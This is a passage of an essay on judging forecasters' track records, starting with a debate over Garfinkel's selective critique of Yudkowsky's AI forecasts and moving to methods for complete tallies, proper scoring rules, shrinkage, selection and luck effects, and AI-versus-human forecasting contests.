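Only the forecasts about nanotechnology and the team's own AI are clear misses, and both were a little less bold than they look in a table. A commenter who worked at MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky had written most of the nanotechnology essay at 17. His date was also not far from the one Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, was giving at the time. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute called its date for AI only a guess that depended heavily on funding.

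The institute's opinion of its own methods gives Garfinkel better evidence of overconfidence. The institute planned a programming language called Flare, and the documentation promised that programmers would use it to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, commented that the premise had seemed ludicrous even then, but that hardly anyone had put any effort into it.

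The 2008 forecast comes from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", where a few programmers have some deep insights and write an AI that improves itself. Garfinkel thinks Hanson was closer to the truth because Hanson stressed computing power and data. Gwern disagrees. He thinks the short, simple programs that took over one field after another as computers grew more powerful are much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's, which had many specialised programs. Garfinkel concedes that Hanson also got some things wrong, such as praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

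Garfinkel has the stronger case on computing power. The leading AI systems now come from companies that use enormous amounts of it, and the commenter from MIRI granted that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much AI would need. Nobody can yet say whether the forecast of a sudden jump to AI far beyond human ability was right. People who expect such a jump will judge the debate very differently from people who don't, so their disagreement about Yudkowsky only reflects their disagreement about AI.

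The 2016 example rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximising the average value of some quantity, called utility. Some readers inferred that any very intelligent AI must pursue a goal single-mindedly and gather resources to reach it. Garfinkel cited Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had rejected that inference. Shah then commented that he rejects only that version of the argument. He said that engineers will build AI systems to achieve things, so the systems may well have goals, and that Yudkowsky's talk could have been a shortened version of this more reasonable argument. Garfinkel answered that he might drop the example.

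### What the commenters objected to

Garfinkel announced the post on the website LessWrong in *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, where a reader asked why he had published something he knew to be misleading when he could have picked the examples fairly. Garfinkel's admission that he had selected the examples warned readers that something was missing, but it didn't tell them how much. Enke's participants knew exactly how many numbers the computer had hidden, and many still ignored them.

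Another commenter imagined hiring an investigator to list every bad thing done by Alice, whom everyone considers very moral. People assumed Alice had done some bad things, so if the list is shorter than they expected, they should think better of her.

Suppose a thorough search would find an average of four bad forecasts for a good forecaster and ten for a poor one, with the usual random variation (a Poisson distribution). Finding exactly five would then be about four times as likely for the good forecaster (15.6% against 3.8%). This comparison requires a thorough search, but Garfinkel used the examples that came to mind. There may be five bad forecasts or fifty, so the length of his list is evidence for neither view.

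Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that such a post punishes people for saying anything important. He argued that many people lack a mixed record only because they never made a big claim, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" to a new field. He feared that readers would defer to cautious people who were themselves deferring to others, and that people who think in public would lose influence because of cherry-picked examples.

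Ngo is right that people shouldn't gain a reputation for accuracy by staying silent. But a person can make a bold claim without being sure of it. Someone who gives a claim a 30% chance and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.81 for someone who gave it 90%. Both contribute the same idea, but the first receives a much smaller penalty. Garfinkel objects to Yudkowsky's confidence, and Ngo himself agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

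### Having the idea first

Several commenters thought the list left out the most important entry in Yudkowsky's record. He had warned about AI when almost nobody else did, and many researchers later came to agree that the risk was serious. Gwern argued that the organisations whose researchers now doubt parts of Yudkowsky's story would not exist without him, so a small move away from his views shouldn't count against him unless the much larger earlier move towards them counts in his favour.

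Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical case in which someone in 2020 puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their own estimates, though these stay much closer to zero than to 50%. That shift doesn't make 50% the better forecast. The five years have since passed without such a war, so the first forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who had said 5% would have 0.0025.

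Garfinkel also separates a person's influence from their reliability. Suppose Yudkowsky had written all the same things but published none of them, and a freak magnetic storm had put the ideas into people's heads instead. He thinks we should trust Yudkowsky's judgment exactly as much as we do now, because Yudkowsky's beliefs would have been just as accurate.

That seems right, although being early is also some evidence of good judgment, since Yudkowsky noticed something that most experts had overlooked. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of his probabilities, because a person who warns of many dangers will be early whenever one of them proves real. Credit for the ideas is also hard to assign. One commenter cited a December 1998 mailing-list message in which Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. That idea later became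 central to the argument Yudkowsky is famous for.

Ngo and Shah disagreed about how much the exact probability matters. Ngo thought a grant-maker could discount Yudkowsky's confidence by half and still make mostly the same decisions, because the main benefit of listening to him is learning which ideas to take seriously. Shah replied that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, prevention does so in more than half of cases, which makes it over 5,000 times as valuable.

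Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. Even at 95%, pandemic work is only about a tenth as valuable as at 50%. Shah's reply is convincing for anyone who divides money between different dangers, but Ngo's point holds better for a researcher who has already decided to work on AI and is choosing which problems to study.

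### Old opinions

One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up a high-school essay, and listed some foolish beliefs of their own from that age. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Both of the clear misses Garfinkel cited date from that period.

Garfinkel replied that few high-school opinions are like this one. Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after much thought, and he helped to found an organisation and spent years acting on it. The belief also closely resembles his current one, since both are predictions that a new technology will very probably kill everyone soon. That makes it more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake.

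A forecast still counts toward a forecaster's record after he disavows it. As one reader put it, if Yudkowsky can disavow his mistakes, so can everyone else. A disavowal can show that he learned something, but the evidence for that is mixed. The commenter from MIRI pointed to a series of essays, about 20,000 words long, on how Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Garfinkel had read them as an account of why Yudkowsky was slow to see the danger of AI, which is a different mistake from expecting technology too early. In a later essay, Yudkowsky also brought up the dates he had predicted wrongly, and praised his younger self for being "plainly and simply wrong" in a way that he noticed. But he disliked the suggestion that one man's error at 19 shows that nobody else can do better.

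The commenter from MIRI added that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky probably expected AI to take longer than most people worried about it did. For instance, he thought computers would take longer to master the board game Go than his colleague Carl Shulman expected. If so, he doesn't always expect technology too soon, and a list of early dates misrepresents his later judgment.

### What Garfinkel would change

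After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote in a long comment that he still thought the examples suggest a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. But he thought the post had not done enough to support its main claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should either have defended that claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

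He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking less of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected to. But he kept meeting people who thought the record was exceptionally good. He reasoned that readers already knew about Yudkowsky's contributions but that they, and newcomers in particular, did not know about the failures.

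He first meant to claim that a dramatic and apparently overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Then he realised that he couldn't be sure he had identified the main beliefs, and that with more thought he might add more favourable ones. A thorough accounting would have taken more time than he wanted to give it, so he dropped the claim and called the examples cherry-picked.

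That was honest, but it took away his best argument. A person has only a few beliefs that shape a whole career, so a critic who lists all of them has hardly selected anything, whereas searching everything someone ever wrote can turn up a mistake by almost anyone.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is prone to false alarms or is sober. For any one strongly held belief, a prone forecaster has a 50% chance of having raised a false alarm, and a sober one has 5%. A critic then reports one false alarm and says nothing about the rest. How much this tells the reader depends on how many beliefs the critic had to choose from:

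| Beliefs the critic could choose from | Chance that the forecaster is prone to false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 50 | 52% |

A critic who can search 50 beliefs will find a false alarm from 92% of sober forecasters, so finding one is almost no evidence against a forecaster. Garfinkel in effect replies that the nanotechnology case belongs near the top of the table, because Yudkowsky built his early career on it.

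### When selected examples are good evidence

A single miss, however the critic found it, refutes the claim that someone is never wrong. Some of Garfinkel's readers may have needed this reminder, since he had encountered the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person who can think clearly about making AI safe. But two clear misses don't refute a claim of high accuracy, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 40 predictions at 95% confidence should expect two to fail. They also don't refute one defender's claim that nobody else who has discussed these subjects for over 20 years has a similarly good record. Refuting that requires the other people's records.

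A single case can also show that a forecaster is capable of a kind of error. Yudkowsky once expected a technology to threaten everyone within about a decade, and he was wrong about the date. Readers who assumed he would never raise such an alarm without good grounds should drop that assumption. The case doesn't show how often he makes this error, which in the table above depends on what the critic left out.

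Selected examples can be stronger evidence when readers know how they were chosen and can correct for it. If Garfinkel had said that he took the central belief from each period of Yudkowsky's career, or every dated forecast in a given set of essays, readers could have checked his choices and worked out an error rate. In the post, he said only that he had chosen poor predictions. His later explanation, that he used "the examples that came to mind", is more helpful but still doesn't give a rule that others could apply.

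Garfinkel's footnote also argues that the misses balance the hits that Yudkowsky's admirers repeat. This can help a reader who has heard only the hits, but combining selected hits with selected misses doesn't show how often he was right. If admirers cite ten hits and a critic cites five misses, Yudkowsky appears to have been right two times in three, whatever the true figure is. A newcomer who has heard no praise of him will be misled in the other direction. Garfinkel said afterwards that he had written for people who had read a little about AI risk and were relying on the views of prominent figures, and that he should perhaps have made this clearer.

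### What a fair tally would need

A complete tally would need to cover all of Yudkowsky's predictions about technology, including those on mailing lists, and report his early and later forecasts separately. Even the early forecasts are hard to grade, because he gave different dates at different times. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020. In 2001 his institute's best guess was 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel cited the 2001 forecast. A defender writing in about 2023 cited the 1999 forecast as a success, since the 2020s seemed likely to be the decade when this would happen.

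That defender guessed that Yudkowsky would have given about a 15% chance to the years from 2025 to 2030, when almost everyone else would have said 0% or 1%. If that guess is right and such an AI arrives by 2030, his forecast was at least 15 times as good as theirs on that point. But Yudkowsky stated no such probability in 1999, and nobody has collected what the others would have said. Anyone tallying forecasts also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which version of a repeated forecast counts.

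Later forecasts are harder to find. One commenter thought it telling that Garfinkel had to go back 15 years for good examples, and another replied that this depends on how many gradable predictions Yudkowsky has made since. Yudkowsky has written that he considers it harmful to name particular years. Garfinkel says he used old forecasts because enough time has passed to see how they turned out. Either way, a strict tally would consist largely of old forecasts, which represent Yudkowsky's present judgment least well.

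Forecasts of extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. One commenter argued that we therefore shouldn't count the failed nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky. Another replied with a story in which one of two prisoners is 99% sure that a device in their room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. If he is right, they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten minutes, so after ten quiet minutes the probability that he is right falls from 99% to about 9%. The first commenter conceded, somewhat reluctantly. A false alarm therefore counts against the person who raised it. But a list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, so those failures don't show that the next forecast will fail.

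The same graders would also have to apply the same rules to Hanson, Bostrom, Drexler and some ordinary AI researchers of the time. Gwern remembers the researchers' opinions on AI safety in the 1990s as terrible. If he is right, Yudkowsky might do well in the comparison despite his misses.

Nobody seems to have made a full tally of Yudkowsky's forecasts. During the discussion, a reader asked what he had predicted better than other people, and someone replied with his early warning about AI but admitted that this was not a complete record. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, a post from August 2023, is probably not a neutral count, judging by its title. Even a full tally would leave ungraded the forecast that matters most, that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. For now, readers can judge that forecast only by the arguments for it and by how well his other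 confident forecasts have turned out.

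## How to compile and read a complete record

Nobody has made a full count of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and the same is true of most people whose judgment others rely on. A *complete tally* counts every case that meets a rule fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. Compiling one can take weeks, and even a careful tally can mislead if the person picked easy questions, if the successes became known before the failures, or if the list is short.

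### Choosing people and collecting predictions

The rule for choosing people should not depend on their results. To measure how well economic columnists forecast, a researcher could take everyone who wrote a regular column for any of three named newspapers in January 2020. For founders or investors, the researcher could use an old company register or archived staff pages like those Jackson and Strebulaev used.

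Dislike can bias the choice of whose record to grade as easily as fame can. The organisers of an attempt to automate Arb's method asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whose records they should grade, and the suggestions included Napoleon, Nixon and Einstein. One reader asked instead for a more or less random selection of people who had made predictions about AI but weren't famous for them. The reader could easily have named a well-known sceptic, but only because they disagreed with the sceptic about AI and thought the sceptic would probably look bad. The reader also said they wouldn't cite a cherry-picked result to a policymaker.

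An organiser agreed that a ranking of many thinkers should cover a good range, but still wanted to pick individuals for separate reports. A full count of one person's predictions is much fairer than a list of their blunders. But if people nominate someone because of known misses, the count will include those misses, and the person's next predictions will probably turn out somewhat better.

The compiler writes down the field, the period and the sources, such as every column from 2020 to 2025 that makes a claim about future inflation, growth or unemployment. Whoever extracts the predictions should copy the exact words and the date without looking up what happened, because a vague half-sentence looks more like a prediction once it has come true. If there are too many to grade, a random sample is enough. The hit rate for a random 100 of 600 predictions is usually within nine percentage points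 of the rate for all 600.

### Grading

The compiler writes the grading rules before checking any outcome. The rules must define words like "soon" and "significant" and specify whether a sentence with three claims counts once or three times, whether a warning repeated every year is one prediction or several, and which source to use for the result. Kurzweil's graders made these choices differently, which is partly why his scores ranged from 7% to 86%.

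At least two people should grade every prediction without seeing each other's grades. The percentage of predictions on which they agree overstates how well they agree, because some matches happen by chance. If two graders each mark 40% of the predictions correct, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them even if both were guessing. Agreement on 80% is therefore only 58% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

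A record should list doubtful cases separately, because the way they are counted can change the score. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* extracted 14,035 forecasts from 670 prediction threads on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. By 29 November 2026 the site had graded 5,807 of them, of which 41% clearly came true. Its yearly table also lists 665 that came partly true. Counting these as misses gives the 41% figure, leaving them out gives 46%, and counting them as hits gives 53%. The site publishes the separate numbers, so readers can choose which method to use.

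The last step is to compare the result with what a simple method would have achieved on the same cases. For a venture, this could be the success rate of companies from the same industry and year. For a forecast, it could be the base rate, or the betting market price if there was one. *The copier line* makes this comparison for ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI and human forecasters. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

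### Scoring probabilities

When people state probabilities, their forecasts need to be tallied with a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score or the *log score*. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave the outcome 90% scores −0.11, and someone who gave it 50% scores −0.69, so scores nearer zero are better. Anyone who gave it no chance at all scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterward.

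*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows how the two rules can disagree, using an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One player gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning and a draw 45%. Another gives Brazil 50%, a draw 30% and Ghana 20%. Brazil wins. The first player has the better log score (−0.60 against −0.69) because they gave Brazil a higher probability. The second has the better Brier score (0.38 against 0.405, summed over the three outcomes) because that score also depends on how a player spread the remaining probability. The disagreement disappears for yes-or-no questions, which most tallies use.

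The Brier score can also be broken into parts that show what a forecaster is good and bad at. Take 100 yes-or-no forecasts, of which 50 were at 80% and 50 at 20%. If 35 of the first group come true and 5 of the second, the average score is 0.16, which has three parts:

- *Uncertainty* is how hard the questions were. In all, 40% of the events happened, so someone who always said 40% would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
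- *Resolution* is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The groups came true 70% and 10% of the time, each 30 points from the overall 40%, which takes off 0.3² = 0.09.
- *Reliability* is the penalty for poor calibration. Each group came true 10 points less often than the forecaster had said, which adds 0.1² = 0.01.

This forecaster beat the base rate by a third (0.16 against 0.24) and would gain very little from better calibration. Most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty that only better knowledge of the events could reduce.

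MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from contests with different events. Someone who always says 10% where it rains one day in ten will score 0.09, while someone who always says 50% where it rains every other day will score 0.25. A score of 0.10 is slightly worse than always forecasting the base rate in the dry place, but excellent in the wet one.

Prizes can also undermine a proper scoring rule, because forecasters may try to finish first rather than be accurate. MacKay was leading the first York contest with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. A player who is behind has an incentive to gamble on something unlikely. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting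 Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest against 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% of the time by misstating two of them.

They also found that the scoring rule on some real forecasting sites, including Good Judgment Open, was not proper. The sites multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of a question's life for which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question ended early, the days before it ended counted as its whole life. Suppose a year-long question asks about an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance afterwards. A forecaster who announces p for those two weeks and zero from then on has an expected score of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p². The lowest score is the best, and it comes from announcing about 74%, although the forecaster believes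 the chance is 10%. Anyone who uses such a site as a source should rescore the original forecasts instead of copying the leaderboard.

### Giving extreme events more weight

Some readers care far more about floods or crashes than about ordinary days. Scoring only the disasters rewards alarmists, and giving disasters extra weight does the same to a lesser degree. If a Brier score counts ten times as much on flood days, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 10% gets the best expected score by announcing 10 × 0.1/(10 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

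Lerch and colleagues describe proper scoring rules that weight forecasts by the question asked instead of by the outcome. One such rule scores a full forecast of, say, tomorrow's river level. For each possible level, it computes a Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the river will stay below that level, and it gives the dangerous levels more weight. The rule applies every day, whatever the river does, so a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a flood gets a worse score on every dry day.

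They tried this on the simulated forecasters from their earlier comparison, counting only levels in the top 5%. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. The extremist, who had looked best when only extreme outcomes counted, now came last. But the perfect forecaster barely beat the uninformed one, so a weighted score may need a great many cases to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one. In several of their simulations, the ordinary log score picked out the better forecast at least as well.

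MacKay gives a simpler rule for scoring forecasts of rare events like earthquakes. Each day the forecaster receives 1 − q points, where q is the stated chance of an earthquake that day. If an earthquake happens, the natural logarithm of q is added to the score, which is a large penalty when q is small. The expected score is highest when q is the chance the forecaster believes. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the daily score by about 0.1 points, but it reduces the penalty if an earthquake happens from 13.8 points to 2.3.

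### Shrinkage

The hit rate in a short record needs to be shrunk towards the base rate. The simplest method is to add imaginary cases that succeed at the base rate. If the base rate is 20% and we add 20 cases, everyone starts with 4 successes in 20. Two successes in two attempts then become 6/22, or about 27%, slightly below ten successes in thirty attempts, which become 14/50, or 28%.

The answer depends on the weight:

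| Record | Raw rate | Weight of 10 cases | Weight of 20 cases | Weight of 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 10 of 30 | 33% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| 60 of 180 | 33% | 33% | 32% | 30% |

With a weight below about 17, a record of two successes out of two ranks above ten out of thirty. The weight should therefore be estimated from data on persistence, the degree to which past success predicts later success. One way is to split many people's records into two halves of n cases each and measure the correlation r between the halves. If each person has a fixed rate of success and the cases are independent, the weight is n(1 − r)/r. With 20 cases in each half, a correlation of 0.5 gives a weight of 20, and a correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of 80.

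Published results can also be used to estimate the weight. In the shrinkage formula, one extra success in ten raises the estimate by 1/(10 + weight), so the 1.6-point gain that Nanda and colleagues found among venture firms implies a weight of about 50. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had succeeded before were 8.5 points more likely to succeed than those who had failed. With one earlier company, the gain is 1/(1 + weight), which implies a weight of about 11. One earlier company is therefore better evidence about a founder than one earlier investment is about a venture firm, though both are weak evidence. These weights are rough because persistent success doesn't come from ability alone.

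Stated probabilities sometimes need shrinking toward the historical frequency too. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 50 events and 10% to another 50, and 30 of the first group happen and 20 of the second. The forecaster knows something, but the average Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. MacKay gives a formula for how much of each departure from the historical frequency to keep, which here is a quarter. The 90% becomes 60%, the 10% becomes 40%, and the score improves to 0.24. If the formula gives a negative number, MacKay advises forecasting the historical frequency.

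Shrinkage works much less well when a few cases bring in most of the money. At the odds used earlier for venture investments, with a 2% chance of returning a hundred times the stake, the average return is 2.6 times the stake but the standard deviation is about 14. An investor would need about 2,900 investments before luck typically moved the average by only a tenth. The weight is also hard to estimate because it depends on how much luck varies the results, and 36% of 50-company portfolios contain no hundredfold deal. Returns within those portfolios have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a weight calculated from them would be about a hundred times too small. It is safer to shrink the share of deals that returned more than, say, ten times the stake, and to report the total return with and without the best deal.

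### Forecasters choose their questions

A tally can include everything a person predicted and still make them look better than they are, because they chose what to predict. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions even when they know the probability exactly. For example, a forecaster whose average is 0.16 should answer only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. The expected score on a question with probability q is q(1 − q), which equals 0.16 at 20% and 80% and is higher in between.

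Two forecasters who both know every probability exactly can get different average scores if they answer different questions. If half the questions are about events with a 5% chance and half about events with a 40% chance, a forecaster who answers all of them has an average Brier score of about 0.14, while one who answers only the 5% questions averages about 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster looks about three times as good despite knowing nothing more.

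Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same questions helps, but good forecasters can still keep their average higher by skipping some questions. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen, the forecaster would beat the crowd by only about 0.001 on the scale Sempere and Lawsen use. Good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering would lower their average.

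Adding up the scores instead of averaging them creates the opposite problem, because forecasters gain by answering every question. One of the two was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and thought someone could reach its top 100 within a few months just by copying the crowd. They also found that at least one of the site's top ten had done worse than the crowd per question.

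When forecasters answer different questions, the usual remedy is to make everyone answer every question, or to compare people only on questions they share. This can change the rankings a great deal. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI system came 37th of 551 entrants in Metaculus's Summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among those it beat just 14. Nobody can make columnists answer a fixed list of questions, so a tally of columnists should compare each prediction with its own base rate and never rank people by raw scores.

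### Early results

Predictions that come true early get graded first. Suppose a pundit predicts in 2025 that 100 things will happen by the end of 2034, and each has a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years. By the end of 2027, about 15 predictions will have come true and none can have failed, because the deadline is still seven years away. The hit rate among graded predictions will be 100% then, but it will fall to about 50% once the deadline passes.

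Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 such events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities seemed too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then looked for the effect in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions, collected in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still to come, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

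The effect is much easier to see in HN Predictions. Among forecasts due by 2029, the site marks 162 as true, 7 as false and 3,876 as pending. Counting only the graded ones gives a success rate of 96%, compared with about 42% for forecasts due in 2025. The overall rate is less distorted because the site has graded thousands of older forecasts. Leaving out everything due in 2026 or later lowers it from 41% to 39%.

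Lehmann's remedy is to count only forecasts whose deadline has passed, even if that means ignoring some well-known results. The wait can be long. In 2008 the United States Geological Survey published the chances of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the Survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at under 10%. Nobody can judge the whole set properly until 2038, even though this forecast looks like a bad miss. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a probability for each year, so that graders can score the years as they pass.

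### Luck in short contests

MacKay calculates how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a weaker one. Suppose every question has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores 0.25 each time. A weaker one always says 60% and scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26, which is 0.01 worse. Luck typically moves the weaker forecaster's score by 0.1 on a single question and by 0.1/√N on the average of N questions. After 100 questions, luck moves the average by 0.01, as much as the gap between the forecasters, and the weaker one still finishes ahead about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the weaker one finishes ahead about 2% of the time.

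David Aldous got almost the same result in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), where a forecaster with an error of this size beats the perfect one about 15% of the time over 100 questions. He also found only a small correlation between scores and real accuracy in the contests he simulated. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) repeatedly simulated a real contest, assuming that its winner had given exactly the true probabilities. That forecaster came first in only 28% of the simulations and fifth on average, and would need about 576 matches, or nine World Cups, for a 95% chance of winning.

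MacKay suggests a rule of thumb that the winner of a 64-match contest is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is more than 0.02. MacKay won in York by 0.002 and concludes that this was probably luck. About half of the top 15 to 20 players did worse than someone who gave each possible result a probability of one third.

Skill shows up in larger samples, as it did for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* says that the institute ranks a new AI model on its ForecastBench only after the model has 50 days of predictions, because shorter records are unreliable.

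Metaculus's contests between people and AI show that a short contest can settle little, even when the organisers do most things right. Both sides answer the same questions, the AI systems can't see the human forecasts, and each team combines the forecasts of ten members. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The implied 95% interval runs from roughly 6 points in favour of the AI systems to 7 points in favour of the professionals.

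| Contest | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won all six contests. If the teams had been equal, that would happen only once in 64 times, but the first four contests were against older AI and are weak evidence about today's. The professionals won the last two narrowly, and equal teams would produce that pair of wins a quarter of the time.

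The result isn't a tie either, as Metaculus points out about the spring contest, where the interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. With scores that spread out, it would take about 800 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point gap from luck. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins, so counting wins would have exaggerated the professionals' lead.

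In summer, professionals also took the top four places, and six of the top ten, when everyone competed individually. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous. Ranking hundreds of individuals gives luck more chances to put someone in the wrong place. Metaculus also ranks individuals by total score, so that an AI system can't win by getting lucky on a few questions. In spring, one system answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average score was good enough for the top five, but its total score put it 41st.

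Other evidence also suggests that the two sides are close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The summer contest is compatible with his claim and with a small lead for the professionals.

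### Automated tallies

Most of the work in a tally is reading and grading, which AI can now do cheaply. Sage, the group that asked for names on the forum, tested this by repeating a small part of Arb's study. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models extract predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov and grade them on Arb's three-step scale. The AI found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb.

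Those rates come from very few cases, so the true share of predictions the AI would find could plausibly be from 45% to 88%, and the share of matching grades from 40% to 89%. Results also varied between runs on the same article, with OpenAI's GPT-4o finding between 6 and 17 predictions and its o1 finding between 12 and 17. The models of 2026 are much stronger and should do better. Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so the matching rate may be lower on an article not used for tuning. The test also skipped the collection of sources, which took Arb five of its eight weeks. It used an article full of fairly explicit predictions, while many famous people only hint at theirs.

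An AI model that grades old predictions usually knows what happened, which reintroduces hindsight bias. *HN Time Capsule* had an AI model reread 930 Hacker News discussions from December 2015 and grade the commenters on how prescient they were, for about $60. *Hall of Fame*, a page on the same site, ranks the commenters by average grade. The top commenter has 25 grades, including an A+ for stressing a security technique that browsers later adopted. The model selected and graded the remarks in one pass, knowing the outcomes, so it may have noticed remarks that proved right more readily than equally firm ones that led nowhere. Ranking by raw average also favours people with few grades, and shrinkage would correct this.

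A compiler could reduce the hindsight problem by using one AI model, with no access to later events, to extract the predictions and write the grading rules, and a second to look up the results. People would still need to check a random sample of the grades. HN Predictions has done the counting on a scale that few human teams could match, but its front page turns the complete tally back into a list of hits by matching recent news with users who "predicted it". One of them wrote on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, and it did a week later. The prediction was presumably easy by then, and the page doesn't show how many others had failed that week.

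AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), despite its title, logs "the loudest public predictions" and had only 12 of them in August 2026. Five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

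A rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. With only five settled cases, the true rate for forecasts like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Choosing loud forecasts also means choosing famous ones, and careful forecasts of modest progress rarely become loud. Forecasts with short deadlines also settle first, and people who promise astonishing things within a year or two are probably wrong more often than people who allow ten. Seven of the 12 forecasts were still open, including several with distant dates.

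For each claim, the site prints the grading rule, dated evidence and a history of changes, and two AI models check the verdict independently. This lets readers find faults that a percentage alone would hide. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The site graded this by whether the number of radiologists fell, and marked the forecast wrong because the number rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That verdict is fair for the advice to stop training radiologists, but Hinton's prediction was about how well AI would read scans, and we can't tell from the number of radiologists whether that came true on time.

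*Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes a public website that would track the records of famous experts, AI company staff and superforecasters. It argues that people now benefit from making vague predictions, and that a published record would reward those who commit to clear ones. The proposal also acknowledges that, under any grading rule, someone could build a good record, use it to change people's minds, and then make a bad prediction when it matters most. It describes this risk as manageable as long as readers don't place all their trust in a few highly rated people.
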